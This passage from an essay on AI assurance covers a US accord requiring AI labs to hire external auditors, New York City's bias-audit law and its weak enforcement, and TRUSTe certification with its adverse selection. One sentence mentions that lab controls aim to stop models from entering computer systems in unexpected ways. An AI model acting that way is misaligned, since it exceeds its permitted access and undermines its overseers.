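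The government that published the roadmap has since left office, but the work has continued. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on creating the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement. The plans include an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Spending money on measurement is sensible, because training more auditors won't help if they have no valid test to run.

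American policy has concentrated on the largest AI developers. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December they accepted deadlines for carrying it out, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should aim to meet by then to review compliance.

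The deadlines are in an odd order, because an audit needs criteria and the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The controls they will audit are meant to stop models from, for example, entering computer systems in unexpected ways. A good audit of those controls would be valuable, but it wouldn't show whether a chatbot treats women fairly or explains its answers honestly.

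The accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess the companies or what independence requires. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Another firm might agree to examine so little that it is bound to reach a favourable conclusion. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work in the industry and could gain from rules that favour established firms. The argument about price is still persuasive, because a client who only wants a signature will choose the cheapest auditor.

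### New York's bias audits

New York City provides some of the best evidence on the effects of compulsory outside audits. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

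New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its regulations define independence more clearly than the American accord does. An auditor can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The auditor can still receive a fee from the company whose tool it examines.

#### What the auditor calculates

The main figure is the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratio for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them.

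Suppose our bank uses software to shortlist 1,000 job applicants, with these invented results:

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

The ratio is 0.89 for all women compared with all men, and 0.82 for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants. Both are above the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.8. The low figure for Black women appears only when race and sex are combined, so requiring those combinations is a strength of the law.

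*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that finding a disparity creates no legal duty under the law, so the bank need not act on the 0.72. It can publish the table and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Auditors also have a good deal of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit should examine only the software or the whole hiring process around it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an approach that adds reviews of governance and risk to the required calculation. Another auditor could calculate only the ratios and still satisfy the law, and a job applicant might see little difference between the resulting summaries.

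An employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data, which makes the result less relevant if their applicants and jobs are quite different. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their work at an auditing company and also identify the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered as weaknesses. For example, a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still have perfect ratios for sex and race.

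#### How many employers published one

In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere reported that 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This means fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, but an outsider can't tell which were exempt and which were hiding their software. Some probably used no such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. An employer that lets a recruiter glance at the software's ranking can argue that the recruiter makes the decision. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* cites employers' discretion over whether the law covers them as one reason for the low numbers,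 along with a lack of data on applicants' race and gender.

More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. Researchers had very little such material to study before the law, so the reports are useful even if many contain little detail.

The published results may make the tools as a group look fairer than they are. Nearly all the ratios in the audits that the Cornell researchers found were above 0.8. Most hiring software may meet that standard, but an employer that got a bad result had a reason to stop using the tool, decide that the law didn't apply, or withhold the result. The first response would be a success for the law, while the other two would leave applicants no better off. We can't tell from the published ratios how common each response was.

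#### What the comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17. These potential breaches don't prove that the companies discriminated against anyone.

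The difference is large enough to show that someone has to review the checkers' work. The department also had trouble spotting employers that disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Enforcement depended heavily on complaints, but job applicants often didn't know that software had screened them and so had no reason to complain. An employer that published a poor audit was therefore easier to catch than one that published none.

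Fines start at $500, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes, and each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation, so a long breach could become expensive. But a fine has little effect if the employer doesn't expect to be caught. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The low numbers from 2024 therefore come from a period of weak enforcement, and the law might do more if it were better enforced.

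### Who seeks a voluntary certificate

If a certificate is voluntary, the companies that want it most may not be the best ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. A well-known bank gains little from a certificate because its customers already trust it. A dubious lender has more to gain, and it can get certified easily if the certifier's checks are lax.

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman compared certified sites with others in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites with automated software. Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference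 remained among complex commercial sites.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides' figures could be correct. Suppose 1,000 sites apply and 100 are untrustworthy. The certifier persuades 46 of them to reform and misses the other 54. This nearly halves the number of untrustworthy sites, but 5.4% of the sites with the seal are still untrustworthy, more than twice the share elsewhere. Certification can therefore improve the companies that apply and still mislead customers who use the seal to choose between companies.

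The two organisations were also measuring different things. TRUSTe certified what sites did with personal information, while SiteAdvisor's ratings covered wider hazards such as unwanted email and harmful downloads. A site could keep its privacy promises and still be a bad place to shop. In TRUSTe's defence, it never promised to check for everything. But the seal was supposed to inspire trust, and few shoppers would have known which kind of trust they were being offered. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed it.)

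Edelman (2006) blames the certifier's incentives, because a company that is paid for each certificate earns nothing by refusing one. Stricter rules seem to help, since BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat tougher requirements, did not attract worse sites in the same way. That comparison covers only two schemes from an earlier period of the internet, and an AI certificate may attract different applicants. For example, large companies often demand certificates from their suppliers, which would bring in good suppliers along with dubious ones. Researchers could repeat Edelman's study by comparing complaints or error rates at companies with and without ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

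### A floor or false reassurance

The case for certificates is that a borrower can't inspect a bank's model. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group points out that people trust light switches and restaurant kitchens because someone with expertise has checked them or trained the people who run them. Even if a certificate doesn't identify the fairest bank, it can protect borrowers from the worst lenders by keeping out those that have never measured their error rates.

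Preparing for an assessment can also lead to improvements before anyone issues a certificate. TRUSTe claimed that every site it certified had to change something, which is evidence of this, although TRUSTe is an interested party and some of the changes may have been trivial. A bank that has to gather its test data, name a responsible manager and explain its choice of metric will probably discover problems it would otherwise have missed. Some of that benefit remains even if no customer sees the certificate.

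The case against certification is that people assume a certificate covers more than it does. A loan applicant who sees a bank's ISO/IEC 42001 badge may assume that an expert has tested the loan model for bias. The applicant may then accept a refusal they might otherwise have challenged, which can leave them worse off than if the bank had published nothing. The bank's managers can also use the certificate as an excuse to stop looking for bias.

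Both effects can occur at the same bank, and the balance depends largely on how much the certifier requires. A minimum standard needs a fixed limit, which an AI Verify report can't provide because the company sets its own. India's fairness rating has a limit, but a bank can meet it by choosing its metrics carefully. An inspector can fail a kettle for leaking too much current because engineers settled the limit long ago. For a loan model, a government would first have to choose the metric and the limit.

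The public normally sees only the companies that passed, which makes a strict certifier hard to distinguish from one that approves every applicant. TRUSTe published an overall failure rate of 12%, but a shopper couldn't use it to check a particular site. A certifier could keep a public register of each certificate's scope, the version of the system it covers, and any refusal or withdrawal. Companies would object, and some might not apply. Under a voluntary scheme the certifier would lose their fees, so a government that wanted such a register would probably have to make it compulsory.
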